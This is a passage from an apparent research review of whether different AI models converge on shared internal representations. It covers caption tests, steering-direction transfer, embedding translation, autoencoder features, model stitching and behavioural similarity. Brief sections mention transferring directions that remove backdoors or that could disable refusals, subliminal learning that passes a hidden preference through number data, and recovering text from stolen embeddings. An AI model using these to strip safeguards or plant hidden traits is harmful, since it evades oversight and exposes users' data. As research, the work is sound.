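Caption length alone doesn't explain the difference. Herbst and colleagues had a language model cut the DOCCI captions to about a tenth of their length, keeping the most important content. Agreement fell, but its correlation with MMLU was still 0.59. They conclude that captions must be clean and visually informative for the trend to appear.

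GSM8K scores did not correlate significantly with agreement on any of the caption sets. Herbst and colleagues suggest that science and general knowledge questions draw on facts about the world that a vision model may also represent, while school maths depends much less on such facts. If so, agreement with a vision model is a poor measure of a language model's general ability.

The difference between caption sets is less certain than it looks. With 21 models, the 95% interval is roughly 0.32 to 0.85 for the correlation of 0.66, and 0.04 to 0.74 for the correlation of 0.46. Several of the models belong to the same families, so they provide less independent evidence than 21 unrelated models would. Both comparisons use the same models, which helps, but showing that captions matter this much would require a direct test of the difference.

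The result also answers a different question from the 55-model check. Herbst and colleagues asked whether stronger models tend to agree more with DINOv3 across the whole range from old, weak models to new, strong ones. Koepke and colleagues asked whether a line fitted to older models predicts newer ones. Both findings could be right if agreement rises at first and then levels off. The correlation of 0.46 comes from the same Wikipedia pairs where the fitted line failed to predict newer models. To show that better captions remove the levelling off, Herbst and colleagues would need to fit the trend to older models on DOCCI and test it on newer ones.

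### Several captions for one picture

All the results so far depend on pairing each picture with a single caption. The mathematical argument for the hypothesis relies on the same one-to-one assumption. Koepke and colleagues relaxed it with a dataset that has 12 generated images for each text prompt and 11 generated captions for each photograph.

Adding images while keeping the texts fixed reduced the neighbour score at k = 10 from 0.119 to 0.012. Adding captions while keeping the photographs fixed reduced it from 0.110 to 0.008. To see why, suppose there are 12 images for the prompt "a lighthouse at dusk". Each image's nearest neighbours are mostly the other 11, but the prompt's nearest neighbours have to be other prompts. The two sets of neighbours therefore barely overlap, however similar the models are.

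CKA and RSA hardly changed in the same test. CKA, for example, stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 when images were added. The team therefore treats the fall as a limitation of the neighbour score rather than as evidence that the models disagree. This limitation is still a problem for the original experiment, because the neighbour score supports the hypothesis best but works as intended only on data paired one to one.

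### Coarse and fine structure

Koepke and colleagues used the ImageNet validation set, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, to find out what vision and language models do share. They used Gemini to caption the photographs at several lengths. They then compared the calibrated scores for vision-language pairs with the scores for pairs of vision models, which serve as a ceiling.

Agreement between vision and language reached 83% to 92% of the ceiling when measured by CKA, but only 51% to 58% when measured by RSA. CKA depends mostly on the few directions in which activations vary most, whereas RSA depends on the ranking of all the distances between activations, which also reflects much finer differences.

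They tested this explanation by reducing each model's activations to their main directions of variation and adding the rest back gradually. RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was highest, at 0.75, with just three directions, and fell to 0.55 with all of them. For two vision models or two language models, adding directions lowered RSA by at most 0.02. The smaller directions therefore contain structure, not just noise, that is shared by models of the same kind but not between vision and language models.

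Longer captions increased agreement only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words, although the captions went on to 1,000 words or more. The team concludes that the two kinds of model organise fine detail differently. They compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of an *Umwelt*, the world as a particular animal perceives it, which differs between a tick and a bat in the same forest.

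Two of their results fit this account less well. When they used RSA only within classes, such as among photographs of one breed of dog, agreement between vision and language models reached 77% to 85% of the ceiling. When they averaged each class into a single point and compared only the classes, agreement was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 between the least similar pair of vision models. If vision and language models agreed on coarse structure but disagreed on fine structure, the comparison within classes should have been much further from its ceiling. One possible reason it wasn't is that vision models also agree less with each other within a class, which would lower the ceiling there.

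A result from Herbst and colleagues also suggests that the shared structure involves more than three directions. They compressed activations in a similar way before computing the neighbour score. The language models had 1,536 to 5,120 directions before compression, and about 100 were enough to preserve most of the agreement between vision and language models, but very strong compression destroyed it. Three directions may be enough to order the photographs roughly similarly by distance, but not to pick out the same ten neighbours.

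The ImageNet work also qualifies the claim that overall similarity disappears after calibration. When Koepke and colleagues gave the original 1,024 Wikipedia pictures new captions, calibrated CKA was 0.66 with the shortest captions and 0.82 with longer ones. Gröger and colleagues used the original captions, which scored lower than any of these. Vision and language models can therefore share a lot of overall structure, but there is still little evidence that they share more as language models improve.

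### What counts as a high score?

Huh and colleagues could not say whether their top score of 0.16 was high or low. Herbst and colleagues provide some reference points. The neighbour score between separately trained vision and language models exceeds 0.3 with DOCCI captions or with the short human-written captions in the COCO dataset. Models trained on the same kind of data score about 0.5.

Surprisingly, the separately trained models also did better than CLIP, which was trained on pictures and captions together. CLIP's own image and text halves scored 0.32 on COCO and 0.29 on DOCCI. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a newer model trained on both kinds of data, did better still, with 0.41 and 0.45. CLIP is trained to put a picture close to its own caption, which is a different goal from giving the two the same neighbours, so its low scores don't mean that it is bad at matching pictures with captions.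 CLIP also can't process a long caption in one piece, so Herbst and colleagues had to split the DOCCI captions and average the results, which may have reduced its accuracy there.

Koepke and colleagues found calibrated RSA of 0.92 to 0.99 between language models that read the same generated captions for the Wikipedia pictures. This is direct evidence that language models arrange the same text in very similar ways, and it is much stronger than any evidence from their agreement with vision models. The reason for the similarity is less clear, since language models also share a great deal of training data.

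### Replies and other domains

The original authors have discussed the criticism with the first two groups to publish it. Gröger and colleagues contacted them before publishing, and Brbić described the response as "very constructive", according to *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, an article from the group's Swiss university, EPFL. Koepke and colleagues thank Isola in their paper for engaging openly with their disagreements. Neither source records which points the original authors accept. Before the re-tests appeared, Isola told Quanta Magazine that half the field found the hypothesis obvious and the other half found it obviously wrong, and that he and his co-authors were happy with that.

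Tests on video and sound have given mixed results. Gröger and colleagues compared language models with video models and found a clear trend in the neighbour score, but only for the two larger video models. They found no trend with calibrated CKA. Koepke and colleagues used a different video model and found only a weak trend for video and none for sound. They suspect this was partly because the sound recordings had very short captions.

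Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested models that predict what happens next in simulated tasks, such as pushing an object or moving a rope. Each system had a fixed vision model that turned images into vectors and a trainable predictor that learned to forecast the next vectors. The researchers used the same predictor design throughout, varied the vision model, and measured how far the predictors came to share neighbours.

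In most tasks, predictors paired with different vision transformers grew more alike over ten rounds of training. They had often started out less alike than the vision models, so their similarity did not simply come from those models. The predictor paired with a ResNet, which is not a transformer, stayed different. This may be because convergence depends on shared design, or because the ResNet system was less competent, as it performed worst in four of the five tasks. The experiment can't separate these two effects. Similarity also did not rise steadily when training continued for up to 50 rounds.

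The same problem with width arises when researchers compare language models with brain scans. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 such studies in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*. Most of the studies fit a linear map from a model's activations to brain activity and measure how well it predicts new scans. Larger models usually do better, and the review presents this as support for the platonic hypothesis. But when one of the studies accounted for width by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same width, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed.

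### What would settle it

Nobody has yet combined careful captions, a gallery with very close neighbours, and current language models. Herbst and colleagues used careful captions but at most 1,024 pairs. Koepke and colleagues had millions of pairs, but their detailed captions for the large gallery all came from one model, Gemini, so any detail it tends to leave out would be missing from all of them.

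A decisive experiment would need all three. It might not need millions of captions, because the test depends on how close the neighbours are. Ten thousand photographs of cars, each carefully described by a person, would force the models to make fine distinctions. Researchers could then measure agreement across many neighbourhood sizes, using language models from several generations and vision models that improve alongside them.

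The experiment would also need a fairer ceiling. In the existing comparisons, two language models read the same caption, while a vision model and a language model get different inputs, a photograph and its caption. Two people could instead describe each photograph independently, and each language model could read one of the descriptions. The language models would then no longer have identical information, because one person might mention a car's colour and the other its make.

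If a vision model and a language model agreed about as much as these two language models do, missing information would be enough to explain the gap. If they agreed much less, that would support Koepke and colleagues' view that the two kinds of model organise detail differently. If agreement about the very closest neighbours rose with each generation of models, that would be the evidence the Aristotelian hypothesis now lacks.

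## Can a direction found in one language model be used in another?

A similarity score between two models' activations can be high even if the models use those activations differently. A stronger test is to take a direction found in one model and use it in another. Researchers can often make a language model write about a subject by adding a vector in a particular direction to its activations, which they call steering. Suppose steering with one direction makes model A write about elephants. If we map that direction into model B, add it to B's activations, and B then writes about elephants too, the models share something that affects what they do.

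Transferring a direction between models is a stricter test than a similarity score because the map between them has to work on examples that researchers did not use to fit it. The mapped direction also has to change the receiving model's output, ideally in the same way as that model's own direction would.

### A direction for every word

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested this on language models from different families. They used the Jacobian lens, a method that Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced earlier that year. For each word, the lens finds the direction at a chosen layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, either immediately or later in the text.

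1. Calculate how much each number in the model's final activation vector would change if each number at the chosen layer rose slightly. The results form a matrix called the Jacobian.
2. Average this matrix over many texts and positions to get J.
3. Take the word's output vector u, whose dot product with the final activation vector gives the word's logit. The word's direction at the chosen layer is v = Jᵀu.

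Suppose activation vectors have two numbers. Raising the layer's first number raises the final vector's first number by the same amount. Raising the layer's second number raises the final vector's second number by the same amount and its first number by twice that amount. If the output vector for "dog" is (1, 0), the direction for "dog" at that layer is (1, 2). Of all small changes of a given size to the layer's vector, a change along (1, 2) raises the logit for "dog" the most.

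The calculation is exact only for very small pushes, but the directions also work for large ones. In 18 of 19 models, adding a word's direction about halfway through the network made that word the most likely of 1,500 candidates for at least 92% of the words tested. For the other model, Qwen3-8B, the figure was 52% at that depth and 98.7% at a later layer.

### Do the directions have the same arrangement?

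Before fitting any map, Murphy and Brostow compared how 23 models arrange the directions for 1,456 words. The models have 160 million to 32 billion weights and come from the Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families. They compared models from different families using a bias-corrected version of CKA, and the average score rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. When they shuffled the words, the score was 0.002.

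Some of this agreement comes from the output vectors, because the lens computes every direction from one of them. The output vectors alone scored 0.64. When the researchers gave ten models random layers but kept their trained output vectors, the late-layer score was 0.57. Training the layers therefore adds about 0.2 to that score.

Simple word statistics explain little of the agreement. The score was still 0.72 after the researchers removed what they could predict from how often words occur together in Wikipedia and from GloVe, an older set of word vectors based on such counts. However, models trained on overlapping text could have learned the same subtler statistics, which this control doesn't remove. The models' ordinary activations agreed about as well as their word directions, at 0.76, or 0.88 with extreme values cut off.

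Within families, the late-layer score rose by about 0.05 for every tenfold increase in size, but most of the rise came below about a billion weights. Gemma-3's late-layer scores were only 0.66 to 0.71, below every other family's at all sizes. Gemma-3 models were also the only ones whose word directions had a few axes with extreme values, but it's not clear that this caused the low scores. Across all the models used in the steering test, removing the ten most dominant directions made transfer slightly worse.

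### Steering one model with another's directions

For the steering test, Murphy and Brostow used 17 of the models to form 56 pairs, each with a source and a receiver from different families. They fitted a Procrustes rotation on the directions for 6,000 words. They then rotated the source's directions for 300 other words into the receiver's space and added them to its activations. No test word shared a stem with a fitted word, so a rotation fitted on "walking" was not tested on "walked".

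They compared the rotation with the best unconstrained linear map on two measures. The first was how often the intended word became the most likely of 2,500 candidates. The second was how well the transferred direction reproduced the side effects of the receiver's own direction. For example, pushing a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely than "carburetor". The table gives the correlation between the whole patterns of changes that the two directions cause.

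| Direction added to the receiver | Intended word ranked first (mid-depth) | Side effects (mid-depth) | Side effects (late layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated from the source | 95.5% | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Mapped linearly from the source | 91.7% | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Receiver's own | 98.2% | 1 | 1 |

The paper's main figure is that a rotation recovers 92% of the steering capability of an unconstrained linear map. This is the ratio of these side-effect correlations (0.78/0.85 and 0.72/0.78). The rotation did at least as well as the linear map at making the intended word most likely, but this is a fairly weak test because the pushes were about as large as the activations' typical variation and were applied at almost every position. The side effects are better evidence, and a rotation fitted to mismatched words reproduced none of them.

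Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in scale. Rescaling each model's axes by how much its own directions vary, then rotating them, raised the correlations to 0.84 and 0.77, almost the same as the linear map's.

Transfer between language models doesn't depend on the Jacobian lens, since rotating ordinary activations worked about as well (0.81). Steering toward the same word also has different side effects in different models. When the researchers steered each model with its own word directions, the side effects in two models from different families correlated at only about 0.44 to 0.51. A transferred direction can therefore behave much like the receiving model's own direction but have different side effects than it had in the source model.

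### Why might a rotation be enough?

It is surprising that a rotation works so well, because even identical predictions guarantee only that a linear map connects two models' final vectors, and a linear map can stretch some directions more than others. Murphy and Brostow partly attribute this to normalisation. Each layer of a transformer rescales the activation vector to a standard length before using it, so the model's other weights cannot compensate for uneven stretching.

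Doubling the first number in every activation vector changes what the model computes, because once the vectors are normalised to length 1, no linear map in the next layer can undo the doubling. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each normalise to themselves with or without the doubling, so the map would have to leave both unchanged, and a linear map that does this leaves every vector unchanged. But (3, 4) normalises to (0.6, 0.8) without the doubling and to about (0.83, 0.55) with it, so the map would have to change that vector. A linear map can undo a rotation, because rotations preserve length.

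Normalisation therefore gives the angles inside each model a definite meaning, but it doesn't explain why two separately trained models have similar angles. Murphy and Brostow also trained small vision models without normalisation layers, and the rotation did no worse relative to the linear map. They suggest that the models share angles because they learn the same relations between concepts, as the platonic hypothesis predicts, but they did not test this.

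### Steering models that handle images

Murphy and Brostow also rotated word directions from language models into Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about pictures. They showed it two copies of a photograph side by side and added the difference between two directions, such as "elephant" minus "dog", to one half. The model named the new object in that half alone on 92% of tests, compared with 90% when that half contained a photograph of the new object. The effect doesn't depend entirely on the picture, because the model also named the new object on 26% of tests with a plain grey image.

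Image classifiers that have never seen text are a better test of separate learning than Qwen3-VL, which learned from pictures paired with text. Language models' directions still raised the score of the right class in these classifiers, but had only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own directions. Transfer from the classifiers to language models reached 20%. About two thirds of the increase also went to closely related classes, so much of what transferred was a broad category. The word directions of DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn without labels, agreed with those of language models less than in a control with random layers.

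### Translating embeddings without pairs

All these maps need pairs, such as the direction for "dog" in both models. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes vec2vec, a method that works without pairs. It translates text embeddings, which are single vectors that represent whole passages, mostly for search. The models that produce them learn to place passages with similar meanings close together.

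Vec2vec takes two collections of embeddings, made by different models from different texts, and trains a translator with four goals:

- A translated vector should look like a real one. A second network learns to tell the two apart, and the translator learns to fool it.
- Translating a vector into the other model's space and back should return the original.
- Passing a vector through the translator's shared internal format and back into its own space should also return the original.
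- Any two passages should be as similar after translation as before.

Jha and colleagues tested their translation method on embeddings of about 8,000 passages, checking whether each translated embedding was closest to the target model's embedding of the same passage. Between 82% and 100% were, depending on the models. Six of the twenty translations from one model to another were trivial, because both models were built on BERT and their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation. When the models didn't share a base model, untranslated vectors did no better than chance.

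The method needs a lot of data from similar sources. With a million embeddings from each model, accuracy for one difficult pair was about 92%. It fell to 81% with 50,000 embeddings from one of the models and to 1% with 10,000. Training is also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. For the same pair, training without the round trip or without preserving similarities reduced accuracy to zero.

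Accuracy also fell on unfamiliar text. The translators, trained on questions and Wikipedia answers, still did well on tweets for most pairs of models, but their accuracy on medical records ranged from 1% to 100%. Translation to and from CLIP, which was trained partly on images, worked at most 72% of the time, and almost never for two of the five text models.

In the worst medical case, the translated vectors still had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 with the correct ones. Dar (2025) explains in *mini-vec2vec* that this measure can mislead because the average of all embeddings accounts for roughly 30% to 70% of each one's length, so even embeddings of unrelated passages point in similar directions.

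Dar also found a much simpler way to translate. The method subtracts the average from each model's embeddings, sorts them into 20 clusters, and matches the two models' clusters by comparing how similar each model's clusters are to one another. It repeats the clustering and matching 30 times, then describes every passage by its similarity to the matched clusters, which gives rough pairs of passages. Finally, it fits a rotation to these pairs and refines it repeatedly to produce a linear map.

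Dar used the same five text models and 60,000 passages, including those kept for testing. Accuracy was 96% to 100% for every pair of models, and each run took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with one to seven days on a graphics card for vec2vec. One pair, GTR and GTE, often gave worse results with 20 clusters. Using 30 clusters made this rarer, and even the failed runs were about 90% accurate. The test passages came from the same dataset as the training passages, so the results don't show whether the simpler method would work better on medical records.

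Together, the two studies are good evidence that small text-embedding models arrange similar text in nearly the same way, up to a rotation. The same may not be true of the middle layers of a chatbot, which did not learn to place similar passages together. The similarity between embedding models also creates a privacy risk, because someone who steals a database of embeddings may learn about the texts without access to the model that made the embeddings. Jha and colleagues translated embeddings of company emails into a known model's space and recovered some information from up to 80% of them, as judged by GPT-4o.

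### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features?

People can interpret many of the features that sparse autoencoders find in activations. If different models had the same features, researchers could label them once and reuse the labels. McCann's experiment on copies of Pythia-70m showed that an autoencoder from one copy can rebuild another copy's activations after a rotation. The experiment doesn't show whether an autoencoder trained on the second copy would have found the same features.

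Dhimoila and colleagues distinguish translation, which is whether features computed from one model's activations can rebuild the other's activations, from concept consistency, which is whether the features themselves match one to one. An autoencoder usually has more features than an activation vector has numbers, so there can be several ways to describe the same activation. For a picture of a dog, one description might use a single "dog" feature, and another might use "pet" and "barks". Either could be enough to rebuild the activation, even though the features don't match.

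They trained autoencoders on three vision models, with different goals for aligning them, and scored both properties on a scale where higher is better:

| Goal during training | Translation | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Translation | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Concept consistency | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Both, but without paired images | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Both, with 1% of images paired | 0.73 | 0.80 |

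Each goal mostly improved only the property it targeted. The autoencoders were about equally good at extracting features, so the same vision model can be broken down in several ways that work about equally well. Two autoencoders trained on one model can therefore differ, and a feature that appears in only one of them may reflect how it was trained. (This comparison changed the training goal, so it doesn't show how much a different random start alone would matter.)

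Crosscoders can hide this problem. They sum features computed from two models into a single shared list, so the features match by design. Dhimoila and colleagues found a concept consistency of 0.79 on this shared list, but zero when they computed features from each model separately.

The failure without paired images seems to conflict with vec2vec's results. One likely reason is that vec2vec explicitly preserves the similarities between passages, while the unpaired training here only required the overall distributions to match, which many wrong maps can achieve. Vision models may also be harder to align than text-embedding models. In practice, the easiest solution is to use a few pairs, which take little effort to collect for two language models because both can read the same text.

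There is some evidence that language models share features. *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Wang and colleagues that compared transformers with Mamba, a different architecture. Most of the features that the study's autoencoders found were similar in both. So were the induction circuits, which predict the next token by finding an earlier occurrence of the same pattern. But a particular feature in one model may still have no counterpart in the other.

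### When a good map does not change behaviour

Cárdenas Piepereit tried to pass whole activation states between small language models. For each pair, a small neural network learned to turn the source model's middle-layer activations for a question into the target's. The first test checked whether a mapped activation was closer to the target's own activation for the same question than to its activations for 19 other new questions. For three pairs of models that generate text from left to right, it was closer 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. The results were no better than chance when the target was the encoder of FLAN-T5, which reads text in both directions.

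The second test was whether the mapped activation affected what the target wrote. Cárdenas Piepereit gave the target the prompt "Answer:", replaced the activation at the last position with the mapped one, and let the target write up to 25 tokens. An attempt succeeded if the activations for this text were closest to those for the original question. The control repeated the test with the mapped activation of a different question.

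| Source and target | Correct question's activation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 0% | 3.3% |

Only the first pair showed an effect, and the evidence for it is weak. Seven of 30 attempts succeeded, with each of ten questions used three times, and the corrected p-value is 0.047. Even the successful attempts carried over only a general topic. For example, after receiving the activation for "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3-mini wrote about the area of a triangle.

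The two Mistral pairs failed the behavioural test even though their maps did as well on the first test as the working pair's, which shows why a behavioural test is necessary. Cárdenas Piepereit suggests several possible reasons for the failure, including Mistral's size, its lack of instruction training, the choice of layer and the compression of its weights to 4 bits. The method may also matter, because replacing one activation is a much weaker intervention than pushing almost every position in the same direction, as Murphy and Brostow did. The failure therefore doesn't show that Mistral's activations are incompatible with those of the other models.

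### Joining the layers of two models

A more demanding test is to stitch two language models together. Kotama and colleagues did this with a version of Pythia, a transformer, and a version of RWKV, a recurrent model. A recurrent model summarises earlier text in a fixed-size state instead of storing data for each token. As usual in stitching, they trained only the connecting part, which they call an adapter.

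They deliberately chose models that would be easy to join. Both have 32 layers and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, they share a tokenizer, and their original versions learned from the same collection of text. The results were mixed:

| Model | ARC-Easy (science questions) | SciQ (science questions) | Perplexity on WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia alone | 65.3% | 81.0% | 16.2 |
| RWKV alone | 61.8% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
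| 5 Pythia layers, then 27 RWKV layers | 62.2% | 69.2% | 45.0 |
| 5 RWKV layers, then 27 Pythia layers | 59.6% | 70.9% | 93.9 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The joined models correctly answered far more than the 25% of questions expected from guessing, but none matched Pythia. Stopping after Pythia's first five layers gave only 27% and 31% on the two tests, so the RWKV layers were using the converted activations to answer more questions correctly.

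The joined models predicted WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, much less accurately than either original model did. The adapter had learned only from short instructions and responses, and on such text the better joined model had a perplexity of 3.9, close to RWKV's 3.4. A simple linear map fitted to WikiText reduced that model's perplexity on WikiText from 45.0 to 21.7. The adapter's narrow training, rather than a lack of common structure, therefore probably explains part of the problem.

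A working connection also doesn't prove that both models represent the same information. Kotama and colleagues cite experiments by Damian Smith and colleagues in which stitching succeeded between networks for images and birdsong, and even from randomly generated clusters. They reply that a simple linear map already predicted about half the variation in the other model's activations on new text, so the adapter's flexibility can't fully explain why their connection worked. They claim only that these two models share a representation under favourable conditions.

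### Reusing a finding in another model

A word's direction is easy to compute in any open-weight model, so copying it from another model saves little work. Transfer is more useful for findings that take effort to obtain. Murphy and Brostow tested this with directions for seven behavioural traits, extracted from the replies of four chat models. They moved these directions between models using a rotation fitted only on the activations for 6,000 single words. The transferred directions shifted, as intended, every trait they could test. On average, their effect was 57% as large as that of the receiving model's own direction (95% interval: 38% to 78%).

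This is encouraging, because the rotation was fitted on single words and still worked for traits of whole replies. But an effect of 57% could be too weak for some purposes, such as a safety measure that must work reliably. Kotama and colleagues also describe work by Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues, who transferred steering directions that remove backdoors (hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour). The same technique could transfer directions that stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Most of those transfers were between smaller and larger models of one series, which we would expect to be more similar.

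Researchers should therefore treat a transferred direction as a good first guess and check its effect and side effects in the receiving model, using a map fitted to mismatched pairs as a control. The transfer requires access to the internals of both models. Labels for autoencoder features need more care, because a feature in one model may have no single counterpart in another. Before reusing a label, researchers should check that the matched feature responds to the same inputs and has the same effect on the output.

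## Do models that are similar inside behave alike?

We might expect two language models with similar activations to give similar answers and make similar mistakes. We might also expect models that give similar answers to work in similar ways inside, so that a finding about one also applies to the other. Steering experiments don't settle whether either expectation is correct, because they change a model's activations and don't show how alike two models behave without that change.

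### Why neither inference is safe

Suppose two models turn every question into the same two numbers, but one bases its answer on the first number and the other on the second. Their CKA is 1, yet they could disagree on every question.

Models can also behave alike while differing inside. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied simple networks that multiply the input by two matrices. As in the final layer of a language model, the second matrix can compensate if the first stretches the activations, so the similarity matrix can change while the output stays the same. For a task about a hierarchy of items, they found weights that solved it perfectly while the items' activations formed the shape of an elephant.

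Such odd solutions are fragile. Braun and colleagues proved that if a network's answers have to hold up under small random changes to its weights, its similarity matrix must reflect the task. Requiring the network to cope with noisy inputs or do well on new data does not guarantee this. Ordinary training might therefore link activations and behaviour more closely than the algebra requires, but we need experiments to find out.

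*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows that if two representations preserve the same information about the whole input, they also preserve the same information about every task based on that input. This is a very strict kind of similarity, but it doesn't guarantee that two models behave alike. A model need not use all the information it has, so models with identical information can still give different outputs, as the two in the first example do.

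### Similar activations, different answers

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Muhammad Usama and Dong Eui Chang compared 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, which make 91 pairs. The models answered 800 problems, 200 each on maths, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The researchers then computed CKA separately for different problems and layers:

| Activations compared | Average CKA |
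|---|---|
| Hard problems (at most 4 of 14 models correct) | 0.897 |
| Easy problems (at least 10 of 14 correct) | 0.830 |
| Layers before the "decision" | 0.875 |
| Layers after the "decision" | 0.274 |
| Problems where the pair gave the same answer | 0.906 |
| Problems where the pair gave different answers | 0.951 |

The "decision" is the first layer whose activations let a simple classifier predict better than chance whether the model's answer will be correct. Usama and Chang conclude that models represent a problem similarly but reason about it differently.

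The design supports a weaker claim, because all the activations come from the last token of the problem, before the model has written anything. A low CKA in later layers shows that the models differ at that point, but the study never compares the steps of their reasoning. The 0.274 is also hard to reconcile with the CKA of 0.917 that the paper reports for deep layers.

The difference between hard and easy problems does not hold for every subject either. It was only 0.007 for common sense and reversed for maths, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The CKA scores are uncalibrated, and about 200 problems per group is few for vectors with thousands of numbers. But a neighbour score was also higher for hard problems overall (0.645, compared with 0.584 for easy ones), so CKA's bias probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

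Usama and Chang also argue that models share information about whether their answers will be right but hardly use it. A classifier trained on one model correctly predicted whether another model would succeed 66% of the time, only slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9%). Removing the relevant directions from the activations changed 1.5% of answers, but that test used only the five problems that all 14 models had solved. In a larger test, removing them changed 5.5% of answers. The classifier may just be detecting how difficult a problem is, and a model can lose information about difficulty without changing its answer.

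In 83 of the 91 pairs, CKA was higher on the problems where the two models disagreed than on the problems where they agreed (last two rows of the table). A high CKA on a set of questions is therefore poor evidence that two models answer them in the same way. Pairs with a higher overall CKA could still agree more often than other pairs, since this result only compares problems within each pair.

### Similar models playing games together

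In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of open-weight language models with one another. The 23 models, from eight families, make 276 pairs if each model is also paired with a copy of itself. The team measured each pair's similarity by averaging CKA over all combinations of layers, then had the pair play four games that reward cooperation and complete four writing tasks.

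In one game, a model gives a one-word hint and its partner guesses the secret word. The most similar pairs guessed about 66% more words correctly than the least similar ones, according to the fitted trend. In another, both models choose how much money to put into a shared pot, which grows by 30% before they split it equally. An increase in CKA from 0 to 1 predicted 35% more money per player. The predicted increase was 30% for a game about dividing a dollar, but under 5% for a number-guessing game in which the best strategy is always to choose zero.

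Similar pairs also produced less varied writing. The effect was largest for haiku, where the same increase in CKA predicted 3.4 fewer distinct poems out of ten. Writing quality showed no clear trend.

Potter and colleagues accounted for some models doing well with any partner, and for whether the two models were identical, belonged to the same family, shared a tokenizer or differed in size. Similarity was still the strongest predictor, but its effect was small. Going from the lowest CKA to the highest predicted only 0.06 standard deviations more cooperation and 0.09 fewer distinct responses. Differences in general knowledge, measured by MMLU scores, did not explain the results.

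This is reasonable evidence that we can learn something from CKA about how models interact that we couldn't learn from their family names alone. But nobody varied the models' similarity while keeping everything else fixed, so overlapping training data could have caused both the similarity and the cooperation. Similarity and cooperation were most strongly linked in the early layers, which Potter and colleagues take as a sign that a shared understanding of words matters most.

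### How much do answers reveal about activations?

*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) examined the opposite inference by comparing the answers of eight language models with each model's own activations. It used 5,000 common nouns and two tasks from psychology. In forced choice, the model received a word and picked the two most closely related words from a list of 16. In free association, it wrote the first five words it associated with a given word. Two words counted as similar in behaviour if they led to similar responses. The study then used RSA to compare these similarities with those between the words' activations.

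| Compared with a model's activations | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Average activation similarities of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| Its own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText (an older set of word vectors) | 0.20 |
| Its own free associations | 0.18 |

The other models' activations predicted a model's activations much better than its own answers did, partly because an average over seven models contains little noise and partly because language models arrange common nouns in similar ways. Two of the eight models were made by Mistral, and each is included in the other's average, so their common origin may also contribute a little.

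For words left out of the fitting, other models' activations and two sets of word vectors explained 56.9% of the variation in a model's activation similarities. Adding the model's own answers raised this to 58.7%. The answers therefore contain some information specific to the model, but very little, even with more than two million trials per model.

### The same picture from two different networks

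Two models can give the same output for every input and still differ greatly inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) showed this with tiny networks that each draw one picture. Each network receives a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input.

Two networks with the same architecture draw skulls that look identical, but they build them differently. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained the second, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. The Picbreeder network represents the skull's left–right symmetry in its early layers and reuses it, while in the trained network the symmetry appears only at the output.

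The difference matters when the weights change. Adjusting certain single weights in the bred network opens the skull's mouth or makes it wink, while every such adjustment in the trained network only distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles one idea in several separate places, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect each other. They found that rotating the axes did not reveal a tidier structure.

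They suspect that large language models have the same problem. GPT-3, for example, correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers three times out of three, but always got 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. This is only suggestive, since a model can make such mistakes for other reasons, and a network that draws one skull is very different from a language model. But the skull does show that we can't tell from matching outputs how a network will respond to further training, which also changes its weights.

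### A preference hidden in numbers

Similarity scores usually ignore rotations, but some effects may depend on whether two models' weights match directly. One candidate is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain the procedure:

1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers.
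2. Remove every response that contains anything but numbers.
3. Train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

After learning to imitate a teacher model's outputs, a student model sometimes says "cat" far more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found this when the teacher and student came from the same model, but not when they started from different random weights. Their explanation is that when both start from the same weights, imitating any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a similar direction to the change in the teacher's weights. Two models that started from different weights could have nearly identical similarity matrices and still not show this effect.

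Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the explanation on small Pythia models. They compared each student with control students, which learned from the numbers of a model without the preference:

| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among these students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
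| Random start, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
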